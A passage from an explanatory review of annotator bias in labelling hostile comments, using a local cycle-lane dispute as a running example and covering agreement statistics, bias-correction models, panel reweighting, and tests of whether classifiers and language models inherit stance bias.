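Kappa depends on how often annotators disagree, not on which comments they disagree about. Imagine that a lane supporter and a lane opponent label 200 comments, half of them for the lane and half against. They both mark 40 as hostile and 120 as not hostile, and disagree about the other 40. The disagreements could come from carelessness, from one annotator being stricter or from own-stance bias:

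| Cause (invented figures) | For the lane: only opponent / only supporter says hostile | Against the lane: only opponent / only supporter says hostile | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0.52 |
| Opponent is stricter | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 0.55 |
| Own-stance bias | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0.52 |

If the newspaper ignores which side each comment takes, carelessness and own-stance bias produce the same totals: 20 comments that only the opponent marks as hostile and 20 that only the supporter does. No statistic calculated from those totals could distinguish them. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* proposes separate measures of the two kinds of disagreement to use alongside Krippendorff's alpha. These might identify the strict opponent, but someone would still have to record which side each comment takes to find own-stance bias.

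Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation to show why the type of disagreement matters. They created 3,000 items with known correct labels, introduced mistakes and trained a classifier on 2,000 of the flawed labels. They then tested it on the remaining items against both the flawed and the correct labels. When the mistakes were random, the classifier did better against the correct labels, because the mistakes had no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the classifier learned to do the same, and the flawed test labels could make it seem more accurate than it was. In the hardest learning task, this happened even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers consider safe.

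To detect such patterns, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items two annotators disagree about and testing whether their labels are related. This can't work when there are only two labels, because if one annotator chose "hostile" for a disputed comment, the other must have chosen "not hostile", so the labels are always perfectly related. The newspaper would do better to count disagreements as in the table above.

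It could also have annotators label some comments a second time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how well annotators agree with themselves and with one another. If they repeat their own labels but disagree with other people, they probably see the comments differently. If they agree with neither themselves nor others, the comments may be ambiguous or difficult. Repeat labelling would also help to separate carelessness from bias, since a careless annotator is less likely to make the same mistake twice. But lane supporters who all excuse the same abuse would agree with themselves and with each other, which under the proposal would indicate good quality.

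### When everyone on the panel agrees

Annotators with similar politics can agree on a label that a more varied group would dispute. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) call this problem "annotator sample bias".

They also tested how much ideology matters when people judge a party's stance. About 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States read sentences attributed either to a named party or to "X". Some sentences stated a clear position, such as making immigration more difficult. Others only hinted at one, for example by saying that many immigrants were crossing the border. Participants decided whether the party supported something, opposed it, or had taken no stance.

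How far a participant's ideology was from the party's had almost no effect on whether they identified the stance correctly. For the vague sentences, the results differed by country and depended on whether the researchers counted an inferred stance as a mistake. Hiding the party's name did not reliably reduce the influence of ideology.

A one-sided panel may therefore be good enough for deciding which side a clearly worded comment takes. Annotators in the experiment weren't asked whether the sentences were hostile, so it is weaker evidence that such a panel can judge hostility.

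### Scoring bias from four kinds of mistake

Gemalmaz and Yin measured bias and tried to correct it. In their experiment, 110 crowd-workers sorted 12 statements about gun control into fact and opinion. The factual statements came from Wikipedia and the opinions from a debating website. A separate group of 47 workers judged whether a liberal or a conservative would be more likely to use each statement, which gave six on each side. After the labelling, the original workers rated their own politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and 57 leaned liberal, 42 leaned conservative and 11 were neutral.

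"Factual" is the more favourable label, so a worker can favour liberals by calling their opinions facts or by calling conservatives' facts opinions. Gemalmaz and Yin calculated four error rates for each worker:

| Mistake | Statement a liberal would use | Statement a conservative would use |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an opinion a fact | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Calling a fact an opinion | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

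They standardised each rate by subtracting the average for all workers and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a common mistake wouldn't dominate the score. They then added the standardised rates for the two mistakes that favour liberals and subtracted those for the two that favour conservatives. A worker one standard deviation above average on both mistakes that favour liberals, and average on the other two, would score 2.

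Liberal workers had an average bias score of 0.18 and conservatives −0.12, a difference in the expected direction. But neutral workers averaged −0.47, further towards the conservative side than the conservatives. Overall, politics was only weakly related to the bias score.

Gemalmaz and Yin then ranked the statements by how many workers had labelled them correctly and repeated the analysis on the hardest ones:

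| Statements included | Correlation between conservatism and the bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest one | −0.192 | 0.044 |
| Hardest two | −0.243 | 0.011 |
| Hardest three | −0.255 | 0.007 |
| Hardest four | −0.182 | 0.057 |
| Hardest five | −0.221 | 0.021 |
| All twelve | −0.086 | 0.374 |

They suggest that workers relied most on their politics when the task was difficult. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They chose the statements using the same labels they then analysed, and the five selections overlap, so the results don't confirm the finding five separate times. With three or fewer statements, at least one of the four error rates has no statements to be calculated from, so the score can't balance mistakes in both directions. With a single statement, the correlation shows only that one political side got it wrong more often, perhaps because the other side knew more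 about guns.

The answer key is also debatable. It counts "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" as an opinion, although researchers could test that claim. A liberal worker who called it factual got a higher bias score for a defensible answer.

### A model of how opinions affect labels

To correct the labels, Gemalmaz and Yin proposed a formula for the chance that an annotator gives an item the favourable label:

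P(favourable label) = exp(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

- **c** is the annotator's position on a scale from 0 to 1, for example from very liberal to very conservative.
- **s** is the item's position on the same scale.
- **p** is the annotator's resistance to bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **z** is the item's true label, which is 0 if the favourable label is correct and 1 if it isn't.
- **a** is a scale factor shared by all annotators. The larger it is, the less readily they give the favourable label.

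The formula depends only on the true label when p is 1, and only on the distance between the annotator's and the item's positions when p is 0. Because the formula squares this distance, a small disagreement has very little effect.

For the newspaper, the favourable label would be "not offensive". Consider a harmless comment (z = 0) that strongly supports the lane (s = 0.1), with a = 2 and p = 0.5. An ally at c = 0.1 has the same position as the comment, so the chance of the favourable label is exp(0) = 1 and the ally never flags it. For an opponent at c = 0.9, the squared distance is 0.64, so the chance is exp(−2 × 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.53, and the opponent flags the comment about 47% of the time.

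| Annotator | Flags a harmless comment | Flags an offensive comment |
|---|---|---|
| Ally (c = 0.1) | 0% | 63% |
| In the middle (c = 0.5) | 15% | 69% |
| Opponent (c = 0.9) | 47% | 81% |
| Anyone with complete resistance (p = 1) | 0% | 86% |

A majority of three such opponents would flag the harmless comment about 46% of the time, so asking three of them is hardly better than asking one. Replacing one opponent with an ally reduces this to about 22%, because both remaining opponents now have to flag it for a majority.

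The model's estimate can also go against the majority. Suppose three opponents flag a comment and two allies don't. If the comment is harmless, the chance of these five labels is 0.47³, or about 10%. If it is offensive, the chance is 0.81³ × 0.37², or about 7%. If harmless and offensive comments are equally common, this one is about 60% likely to be harmless.

The formula assumes that an ally at exactly the same position never flags a harmless comment, so a single flag from such an ally makes the comment certain to be offensive. Taking criticism of one's own side seriously is sensible, but real annotators sometimes click the wrong button, so one flag does not justify certainty.

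### Estimating the model from labels alone

In the example we knew everyone's position and resistance to bias. Gemalmaz and Yin estimated them from the labels, without using the workers' stated politics. They used expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing the true labels and adjusting the other quantities:

1. Choose starting values. They set everyone's resistance to 0.5 and a to 2, and assumed that half the statements were factual.
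2. Use the current values to calculate how likely each statement is to be factual, given the labels it received.
3. Adjust the positions, the resistances, a and the assumed share of factual statements so that the observed labels become more probable, weighting each possible true label by its probability from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, or stop after 1,000 rounds.

This method can give a poor answer if its starting values are bad, so they ran it three times. In the first run, all workers started in the middle of the scale and all statements at one end. The second run swapped these starting positions. The third started from the worker positions found in the first run and the statement positions found in the second. They kept the run that made the observed labels most probable.

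With 110 workers and 12 statements, the model has to estimate 234 unknown values besides the true labels. It has only 1,213 usable labels, about five for each unknown value, because the other 107 answers were "I don't know". The estimated positions might also reflect something other than politics, such as differing ideas of what counts as a fact.

### When does the correction improve accuracy?

Gemalmaz and Yin compared their method with majority voting and six more elaborate methods, none of which models confirmation bias. They used the labels of all 110 workers and of random groups of 20, 50 and 80, with 100 groups of each size. Their method almost always recovered the correct labels more accurately, and its advantage grew with the number of workers. They show the comparison in a graph and don't give numbers for the size of the gain.

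With only 12 statements, getting one more right raises accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. Drawing 100 groups of workers shows whether the result depends on who did the labelling, but every group labelled the same 12 statements. A different topic, or even different statements about guns, might produce a different winner.

They also ran simulations with 25 workers and 100 items, which allowed them to vary the conditions:

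| What they varied | When their method did best | When it had little or no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the bias | Workers were strongly biased | Workers were only slightly biased |
| Workers' positions | Spread out or polarised | Mostly on one side or in the middle |
| Readiness to give the favourable label | Moderate | Very high or very low |

One existing method was more accurate when workers gave the favourable label very readily. Majority voting could be the best choice when workers rarely gave that label and their positions were balanced.

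These simulations favour the new method because Gemalmaz and Yin generated the labels with their own formula. Some of the simulated workers were also extremely biased. In the simulations that varied workers' positions, for example, average resistance was only about 0.17. Even so, the method had no clear advantage when most of the panel took the same side, which is when the newspaper would most need help.

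They did not test the model on hate speech. The model assumes that items on both sides are equally likely to deserve the unfavourable label, but one side of a real dispute may be more abusive. In Grimminger and Klinger's dataset of election tweets, for example, tweets against Biden were hateful or offensive more often than those against Trump. If opponents of the more abusive side flag more of its comments, the model could count some of their correct labels as bias.

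### Balancing the panel afterwards

A simpler remedy is to represent both sides equally. *Data Bias Management* (2023) recommends choosing the right mix of annotators. It describes a study in which Republican voters were more generous than others when judging whether Republican politicians' statements were true, and the pattern reversed for Democratic politicians' statements. If the labels have already been collected, giving more weight to labels from the smaller group can imitate a balanced panel.

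Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, calculate the weights separately for each item. They divide a group's intended share of the panel by its actual share. Suppose eight lane opponents and two supporters label a civil comment in favour of the lane, and six of the opponents but neither supporter mark it as hostile:

| | Opponents | Supporters | Share saying "hostile" |
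|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 6 of 8, each counting once | 0 of 2, each counting once | 60% |
| Weighted | 6 of 8, each counting 0.625 times | 0 of 2, each counting 2.5 times | 37.5% |

Weighting changes the majority label to the correct one. Ueda and colleagues prove that the weighted share is unbiased, meaning that over many samples it would average out to the share in the balanced group, whatever mix of people labelled the comment. This holds only if the annotators are typical of their groups and each group has at least one annotator. The estimate can also be very unstable. If one of the two supporters had clicked "hostile", the weighted share would have been 62.5%.

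The weighted share should be zero under the newspaper's definition, but it still includes the opponents' mistakes. Ueda and colleagues studied questions with no objectively right answer, so they defined the true result as the vote of an ideal balanced group. That definition suits descriptive annotation better than it suits a newspaper applying a rule.

Instead of weighting, researchers can combine each group's labels separately and then average the results. The two methods give the same answer for simple vote shares, but can differ when researchers use a model that also estimates each annotator's reliability. In a simulation with 200 people in one group and 400 in the other, weighting was more accurate with 100 items, while splitting the groups and using such a model was more accurate with 150 or more. The newspaper's annotators would probably each label only some of the comments, so weighting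 is the safer choice.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to balance training data by copying labels. If a group makes up half the population but only a third of the annotators, its labels appear twice and everyone else's once. The researchers tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, drawn from a population in which half were more inclined to see offence and half less. Classifiers trained on the adjusted labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as those trained on a balanced panel. The adjustment hardly changed the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying labels brought no clear benefit overall, but it seemed to help with tweets that divided the annotators.

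The simulated groups differed in how strictly they judged every tweet, not in which side they favoured, so the test provides little evidence about bias from annotators' own opinions.

### Giving biased annotators less weight

The newspaper could instead reduce the influence of annotators who seem unreliable. Wallace, Cai and colleagues' method, Debiased Label Aggregation, weights labels according to patterns in how annotators vote. They report that it did better than majority voting on several measures.

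Any such method risks misjudging which annotators are unreliable. Many methods give more weight to annotators whose labels agree with other people's. On a panel with eight lane opponents and two supporters, the supporters could look unreliable because they rightly leave civil comments for the lane unflagged. Giving them less weight would make the bias worse. Hinckley may have hidden the bias in a similar way, by discarding students who put too many statements in one pile.

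These methods can also greatly overestimate the probability that a label is correct. In an example from Ueda and colleagues, ten annotators who are each right 90% of the time split six to four, and Dawid and Skene's widely used model gives a 98.8% probability that the six are right. That figure is correct if the annotators' mistakes are independent, but six lane opponents might all make the same mistake.

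Matched comments with agreed answers avoid this problem, because the newspaper can judge annotators by whether they treat both sides alike rather than by whether they agree with the majority. It should then check how many supporters and opponents of the lane remain. If opponents feel more strongly than supporters, most of the annotators who lose influence will be opponents, and the panel may need rebalancing.

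### How much do annotators' backgrounds explain?

Corrections that weight groups are useful only if the groups label differently. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested whether they do with a measure of polarisation called nDFU, which ranges from 0, when ratings have a single peak, to 1, when they have two equally high, separate peaks. It is the largest rise in frequency between neighbouring ratings, moving away from the most common rating, divided by that rating's frequency.

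Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and the five ratings get 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 votes, in that order. The largest rise is three votes, from one to four, and the highest count is four, so nDFU is 3/4, or 0.75. If lane supporters gave all the 1s and 2s and opponents gave all the 4s and 5s, nDFU would be zero within each group, and opinion of the lane would fully explain the polarisation.

Real divisions are messier, and even a random split can produce less polarised groups by chance. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore compare the polarisation within a real group with the average for random groups of the same size. Their score, apunim, is near zero if the group is about as polarised as a random one.

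In the two datasets with about 70 or more ratings per text, both made up of conversations with AI systems, all significant scores were within 0.14 of zero. Some scores were further from zero in the datasets with about five ratings per comment. People who thought toxic comments were never a problem, the group defined most directly by an opinion, had a score of 0.30, but there were few of them.

The sign of these scores is hard to interpret because the published formula gives a positive score to a group that is unusually divided internally, but according to the accompanying explanation the score should be negative. The distance from zero is still informative, but it isn't a percentage of polarisation explained.

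Gender, ethnicity and religion therefore seem to explain some of the polarisation, but often only a little. Opinions on a specific issue could still have a large effect, which these datasets were not designed to measure. The newspaper could apply the same method to lane supporters and opponents, but it would also need to check which side each polarising comment took. Otherwise, it might mistake a difference in strictness between the two groups for own-stance bias.

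### Documenting what can't be corrected

If the newspaper can't correct its labels, it can at least warn anyone who uses them. Draws and colleagues offer a checklist of 12 biases, adapted from one that Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. They recommend using it before collecting labels, when there is still time to change the task, but it can also help to document labels afterwards. Some items, such as workers' fear of not being paid, have little to do with own-stance bias. Others suggest useful checks:

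| Checklist item | What the newspaper could check afterwards |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias: could existing beliefs affect the labels? | Whether supporters and opponents label the same comments differently |
| Anchoring: could an early item become a reference point? | Whether people who began with severe abuse became more lenient |
| Groupthink: could annotators see what others thought? | Whether the labelling page displayed readers' likes |
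| Self-interest: did annotators gain from certain answers? | Whether anyone received a bonus for finding hostile comments |

Draws and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how large a difference would count as bias. They also recommend Bayesian tests, because a non-significant result doesn't show there is no bias. The newspaper should publish the results with the dataset, including which checks it couldn't do. The checklist helps people notice possible problems, but it doesn't include a way to repair the labels.

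Eckman and colleagues note that collecting and releasing information about annotators can raise privacy concerns. In a small town, an annotator's age, gender and opinion of the cycle lane might be enough to identify them to neighbours who may be angry about the lane. The newspaper can reduce this risk by asking only about the lane, storing answers separately from names and publishing results for groups instead of individuals. It should also let annotators decline to answer, although those who decline may have the strongest views.

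Inferring annotators' opinions from their labels also raises privacy concerns. Gemalmaz and Yin's method estimates every annotator's position without asking them. Oesterling and colleagues use each person's past labels to model which features of a text, such as a mention of weapons, lead that person to call it unsafe. A model like this might help the newspaper find annotators who react to insults against cyclists but not to insults against drivers. But the newspaper would also be guessing, possibly wrongly, at political views those annotators never agreed to share.

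## Do trained classifiers and language models repeat the bias?

The newspaper collects labels to train a classifier, which will judge the comments no annotator reads. If the labels favour lane supporters, the classifier could have the same bias. The newspaper could ask a language model for the labels instead, but the model may have picked up a similar bias from its training text and labels.

### How a one-sided shift makes ordinary words look hostile

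Suppose the newspaper trains a classifier on 2,000 comments, half for the lane and half against, and most of its annotators support the lane. Their majority labels come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | For the lane | Against the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Contemptuous comments marked as hostile | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Civil comments marked as hostile | 18 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| All comments marked as hostile | 7.8% | 36.5% |

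The correct share of "hostile" labels is 10% on both sides. Suppose the word "deliveries" appears only in comments against the lane, and at the same rate in civil and contemptuous ones. The word is then no evidence of contempt, but 36.5% of the comments containing it are labelled "hostile". For "school", which appears only in comments for the lane, the share is 7.8%. A simple classifier weights each word by how often it occurs with the label, so it would learn to treat "deliveries" as evidence of hostility and "school" as evidence against it.

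The difference matters most when a comment is slightly harsh. Suppose the word "ridiculous" doubles the odds that a comment is hostile. "Deliveries have become ridiculous" is then rated 53% likely to be hostile, just over the usual cut-off of 50%, while "The school run used to be ridiculous" is rated 14%. With correct labels, both would be rated 18%.

The cut-off can hide the bias or enlarge it. Without the word "ridiculous", the comment about deliveries scores 36.5%, which is below the cut-off, so the classifier doesn't mark it as hostile. But if the annotators had marked 60% of the civil comments against the lane as hostile, the classifier might mark all of them.

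More advanced classifiers use context, so they can learn that "deliveries" is harmless in most sentences. They can also learn to recognise opposition to the lane however someone words it, which would make the bias harder to find by looking for suspicious words.

Annotators' beliefs shift some labels, and Reidsma and Carletta's simulation showed that a classifier can copy systematic mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to infer that classifiers pick up annotators' opinions about an issue. But nobody seems to have tested this by training separate classifiers on labels from opposite sides of a dispute and comparing them on matched comments.

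### Stereotypes, hate labels and classifier errors

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) reported three studies in an early attempt to trace stereotype bias from annotators to classifiers.

In the first study, 857 American adults rated how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent they thought typical members of eight groups were, including immigrants, Muslims, communists and liberals. The first three ratings measured warmth, and the last measured competence. The participants then read a short definition of hate speech and labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on the eight-point scale, they gave 3% more hate labels to posts about it. Across the whole scale, that adds up to about 23% more labels, which would raise an average of three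 posts in seven to 3.7. Warmth made no significant difference.

The second study used 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. This time, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how closely a model of word meanings built from Wikipedia associated each group's name with words for warmth and competence. Unlike in the first study, the majority of annotators labelled posts as hateful more often when they were about groups stereotyped as less competent. The researchers suggest that the trained annotators were more alert to attacks on these groups, or that Gab users attacked them more.

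In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these labels, one using word counts and two based on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. All three raised more false alarms about groups whose names were less associated with warmth and competence. The BERT classifiers wrongly marked as hateful every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". When a group was stereotyped as incompetent, the BERT and word-count classifiers missed more of the hate speech about it, but the RoBERTa classifiers missed less.

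The three studies don't form a single chain of evidence, because the participants in the first didn't label the training data, and nobody measured the research assistants' own stereotypes. The third study also counted any departure from the majority label as an error, so a classifier that copied every biased label perfectly would have made no errors. The study therefore can't show that classifiers learned the annotators' mistakes, only where they added their own. They may have done so because a group's name becomes a sign of hate when many of the posts that mention it are hateful, which could happen even if every label were correct.

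Holding a stereotype about a group also differs from disagreeing with a commenter. A lane supporter can think drivers are friendly and clever and still mark the shopkeeper's request as hostile. The two may overlap, since someone who thinks immigrants are unintelligent is more likely to agree with a post attacking them. However, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the posts.

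### Does it matter whose labels train the classifier?

*ModelCitizens* includes a more direct test, in which the researchers trained the same language model on different people's labels. Members of the targeted group and outsiders rated 6,822 posts, three of each per post. The two groups reached different verdicts on 27.5% of them, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each set of labels and compared its answers with insiders' labels for 669 other posts:

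| Labels used for training | Match with insiders' labels |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Insiders' labels | 75.2% |

The choice of annotators seems to have made only a small difference. The results of training on insiders' and outsiders' labels differ by about 19 posts, and those of training on insiders' and the majority's labels differ by two. Annotators agreed only modestly, so some of the 27.5% was probably chance, which a classifier can't learn. The labels used for scoring also came from insiders, which gives the model trained on insiders' labels an advantage. Scoring both models against outsiders' labels as well would show whether each agrees more with the annotators whose labels it was trained on.

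Two widely used moderation tools did badly on the same posts. OpenAI's tool matched insiders' labels 63.6% of the time, and Google's Perspective 58.6%. About 40% of the posts counted as toxic, so labelling every post harmless would have scored around 60%. The researchers suggest that relying on outsiders' labels may explain the poor results, but the tools may also use a different definition of toxicity or a different cut-off.

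Insiders and outsiders differ in identity, and the annotators didn't report their position on any issue. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a classifier would pick up bias from annotators' own opinions, though it makes this more plausible.

### Are language models less biased than people?

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) compared language models' biases with people's in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, using about 136,000 hate speech labels from more than 8,000 annotators. For each pairing of an annotator characteristic with a target group, such as Christian annotators and posts about bisexual people, they compared the labels of annotators who had the characteristic with those of annotators who didn't.

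They measured how often the two groups' labels differed (prevalence) and how one-sided the differences were (intensity). If two groups differ on 20 labels out of 100, and the first group gives the more hateful label in 15 of those cases and the less hateful label in the other 5, prevalence is 0.2 and intensity is (15 − 5) / 20, or 0.5.

Researchers gave a language model called Solar the characteristics of each human annotator and had it label the same posts. People's labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations, while the model's differed significantly in only 65. Both differed in 36 combinations, but the intensities of those differences were almost unrelated (correlation −0.105), so the model often shifted its labels in a different direction or by a different amount from the people it was imitating.

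These results are not evidence that the model was fairer, because the method detects only differences between personas. If Solar had excused insults to drivers under every persona, it would have shown no bias by this measure, just as a panel made up entirely of lane supporters can agree perfectly. Solar is also small and old by current standards. The posts' targets did not include political camps, so the study did not test whether a model favours its own side in an argument.

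### Giving a model a political persona

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models take on many invented personas and answer the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They then chose personas from the far left and far right and had three models, acting as those personas, label 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. The original dataset classed all of the posts as hateful.

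The table shows their results averaged over four target groups on the left (liberals, communists, Democrats and left-wingers) and three on the right (conservatives, Republicans and right-wingers). The last column applies the formula used earlier for human annotators, which cancels out general strictness.

| Model | Attacks on the left called hateful: left / right personas | Attacks on the right called hateful: left / right personas | Own-side bias |
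|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% / 44% | 55% / 42% | 3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51% / 39% | 44% / 51% | 9 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% / 49% | 58% / 69% | 14 points |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas were stricter about everything. In the two larger ones, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to attacks on their own side. This looks a lot like the group loyalty in the experiments by Muddiman and by Liang and Zhang. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, though they acknowledge that three models from two families are a poor basis for comparing sizes.

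Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On 10,000 posts from a general hate speech dataset, assigning personas to Llama 70B changed its average accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%.

Because every political post was hateful, the experiment can show only that personas fail to label abuse of their opponents as hateful. A persona that called any criticism of its own side hateful would have got a perfect score on attacks against that side. The comparison of left and right personas also doesn't show which side, if any, the models' labels favour without a persona, which is how a newspaper would normally use them.

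Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, seem to contradict this. They gave political personas to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found only modest effects on hate speech labels. The average probability of a "hate" label had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 across ideologies and persona wordings, although the same kind of persona could move a model most of the way across the Political Compass.

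But that average covers posts about all ten target groups, including Muslims, Christians, women and men. If a persona became stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims, the two shifts would partly cancel out in the average, so the two studies are compatible. Debevc and colleagues say that stronger claims about fairness would need matched examples.

Their test of sentiment may be more revealing. The models had to predict whether each of 30 topics was labelled positive or negative in an existing dataset. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas each lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while a centrist persona lowered it by under 3. Debevc and colleagues think a strong political role pulls the model towards that role's view of the topic. An annotator who supports Germany makes a similar mistake by labelling a cheerful tweet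 about France's victory as negative. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test covered only 30 topics.

Some personas can make a model more accurate. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), models given a persona from the targeted group recognised hate against that group better than models given an outsider's persona, and more detailed personas narrowed the gap in error rates.

A persona is still no substitute for asking real people. Weerasooriya and colleagues found that even people could not predict what their political opponents would find offensive in comments about abortion, and Solar's biases were only weakly related to those of the annotators it imitated.

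### Do models confuse stance with tone or toxicity?

A model without a persona could also make the mistake, by mistaking a harsh tone for opposition or opposition for abuse. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy.

*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that models tended to confuse sentiment with stance, labelling positive texts as supporting the target and negative texts as opposing it even when this was wrong. GPT-4 supplied the sentiment labels for this analysis, so the result could have been affected if GPT-4 also confused the two.

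In a more recent test on toxicity, *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) collected replies to fact-checking notes on the Chinese platform Weibo. Each reply had one label for whether it supported the note and another for whether it was toxic. On average, ten models caught only 36.4% of the toxic replies that supported a note. In these replies, as in the lane supporter's attack on drivers, the commenter backs one side and abuses the other.

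The average makes current language models look worse than they are, because two of the ten were older machine-learning methods that almost never labelled anything toxic. Those two scored about 0.01 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If they caught practically none of the supportive toxic replies, the other eight must have caught about 45% on average. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 on all toxic replies, at 0.81. The average also doesn't show whether models mistake support for civility or just miss a lot of abuse. If they mistook support for civility, they would catch clearly more of the toxic replies that oppose a note. Fan and colleagues do describe the models' blind spots as tied to readers' stances.

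Models seem to flag civil disagreement as toxic only rarely, judging by the one count available. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of arguments about AI on Reddit, a model flagged 32 of 654 posts that people had labelled non-toxic. Of those 32, 13 criticised AI products or companies in strong language, and nine merely disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone. Those nine are 1.4% of the 654, but the rate among posts that express civil disagreement would be higher, because many of the 654 may not disagree with anyone. The study's definition of toxicity also included "unreasonable" comments, so flagging a weak argument could be partly consistent with it.

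Instructions can lead models, like people, to confuse disliking something with opposing it. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) includes a prompt to answer "against" if a text opposes the target or "expresses a negative attitude" towards it. Following this prompt might lead a model to mislabel "I can't stand that ugly lane, but keep it for the children" as opposition.

### Should a model replace annotators or check them?

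A model has the advantage of having no personal interest in the dispute over the lane. It won't get angrier as the local argument heats up, and the newspaper can give it the same comment with the sides swapped without the first version affecting the second label. Its labels may still be biased, because developers train language models on human writing and then on human ratings, and both could contain the habit of treating one side's complaints as hostile. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models they tested leaned left and libertarian when given no persona, but they didn't show that this affected hate speech labels.

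Replacing a mixed panel of annotators with one model also removes whatever balance the panel had. Asking the same model ten times wouldn't restore that balance, because all ten answers would share the model's bias.

A language model's bias can then pass to classifiers trained on its labels. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used a language model's labels to train a smaller classifier to recognise stance in Reddit posts about the Israel-Gaza war, and warns that any political bias in those labels could spread to the classifier. The model's labels matched a human annotator's on 87% of posts. There was only one annotator, so the high agreement could also mean that both sets of labels were biased in the same way.

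Using a model to check annotators is safer, provided its mistakes differ from theirs. Suppose a panel of lane supporters wrongly labels as hostile 30 of 100 civil comments that oppose the lane. If the model mislabels 5% of civil comments, independently of the panel, its labels will differ from the panel's on about 28 of those 30, and the newspaper can send those comments to a reviewer. If the model has learned the same bias and repeats 80% of the panel's mistakes, its labels will differ on only six.

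The newspaper should have people label before they see the model's answer, so that they don't copy it. It should also choose reviewers from both sides. Otherwise a lane supporter may decide every disagreement in the panel's favour.

### A test with matched comments

Before relying on a classifier or language model, the newspaper could test it on new sets of four comments like those proposed earlier for training annotators. Each set would contain a civil and a hostile comment supporting the lane, and a civil and a hostile comment opposing it. The sets should be new because a classifier might have memorised any that were in its training data. The newspaper could decide the correct labels using a rule from the codebook in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), which counts a comment as toxic only if the commenter personally uses an insult, a threat or similarly hostile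 language. Under this rule, civil disagreement and reports of other people's abuse are non-toxic.

A few extra comments would help to separate a reaction to words from a reaction to stance:

| Civil comment | What an unusually high hostility score would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Deliveries arrive at nine." | The software reacts to the word "deliveries" |
| "Deliveries still arrive on time. Please keep the lane." | It reacts to the word even in a supporter's comment |
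| "Deliveries take longer now. Please remove the lane." | If only this one scores high, it reacts to complaints or to opposition |
| "The school run takes longer now. Please keep the lane." | If this scores high too, it reacts to complaints on either side |

The newspaper should record the scores as well as the final labels, because scores can shift without crossing the cut-off that decides the label. It should also analyse the comments in pairs. Suppose it tests 200 civil pairs, and the software flags only the comment against the lane in 20 of them, only the comment for the lane in four, and both in another four. The false alarm rates are then 12% for comments against the lane and 4% for comments in favour. If the software were equally likely to flag either side, a split at least as uneven as 20 to four would occur by chance about once in 650 tests.

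Researchers could use the same comments to test whether classifiers learn the bias from people. They would have lane supporters and lane opponents label one set of ordinary comments, then train two copies of the same classifier, one on each group's labels. If the copy trained on supporters' labels wrongly flagged civil opposition more often, and the copy trained on opponents' labels wrongly flagged civil support more often, the difference would have to come from the labels, since everything else was the same. Researchers could also compare a language model's answers when it is given no persona, a supporter's persona and an opponent's persona.

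Matched comments are tidier than real ones, and swapping the sides can change more than the stance. "Drivers are dangerous" may be a complaint about road deaths, while "Cyclists are dangerous" makes a different factual claim. As with the training comments, people on both sides should approve the pairs before researchers use them. Researchers should also repeat the comparison on real comments labelled by a balanced panel.
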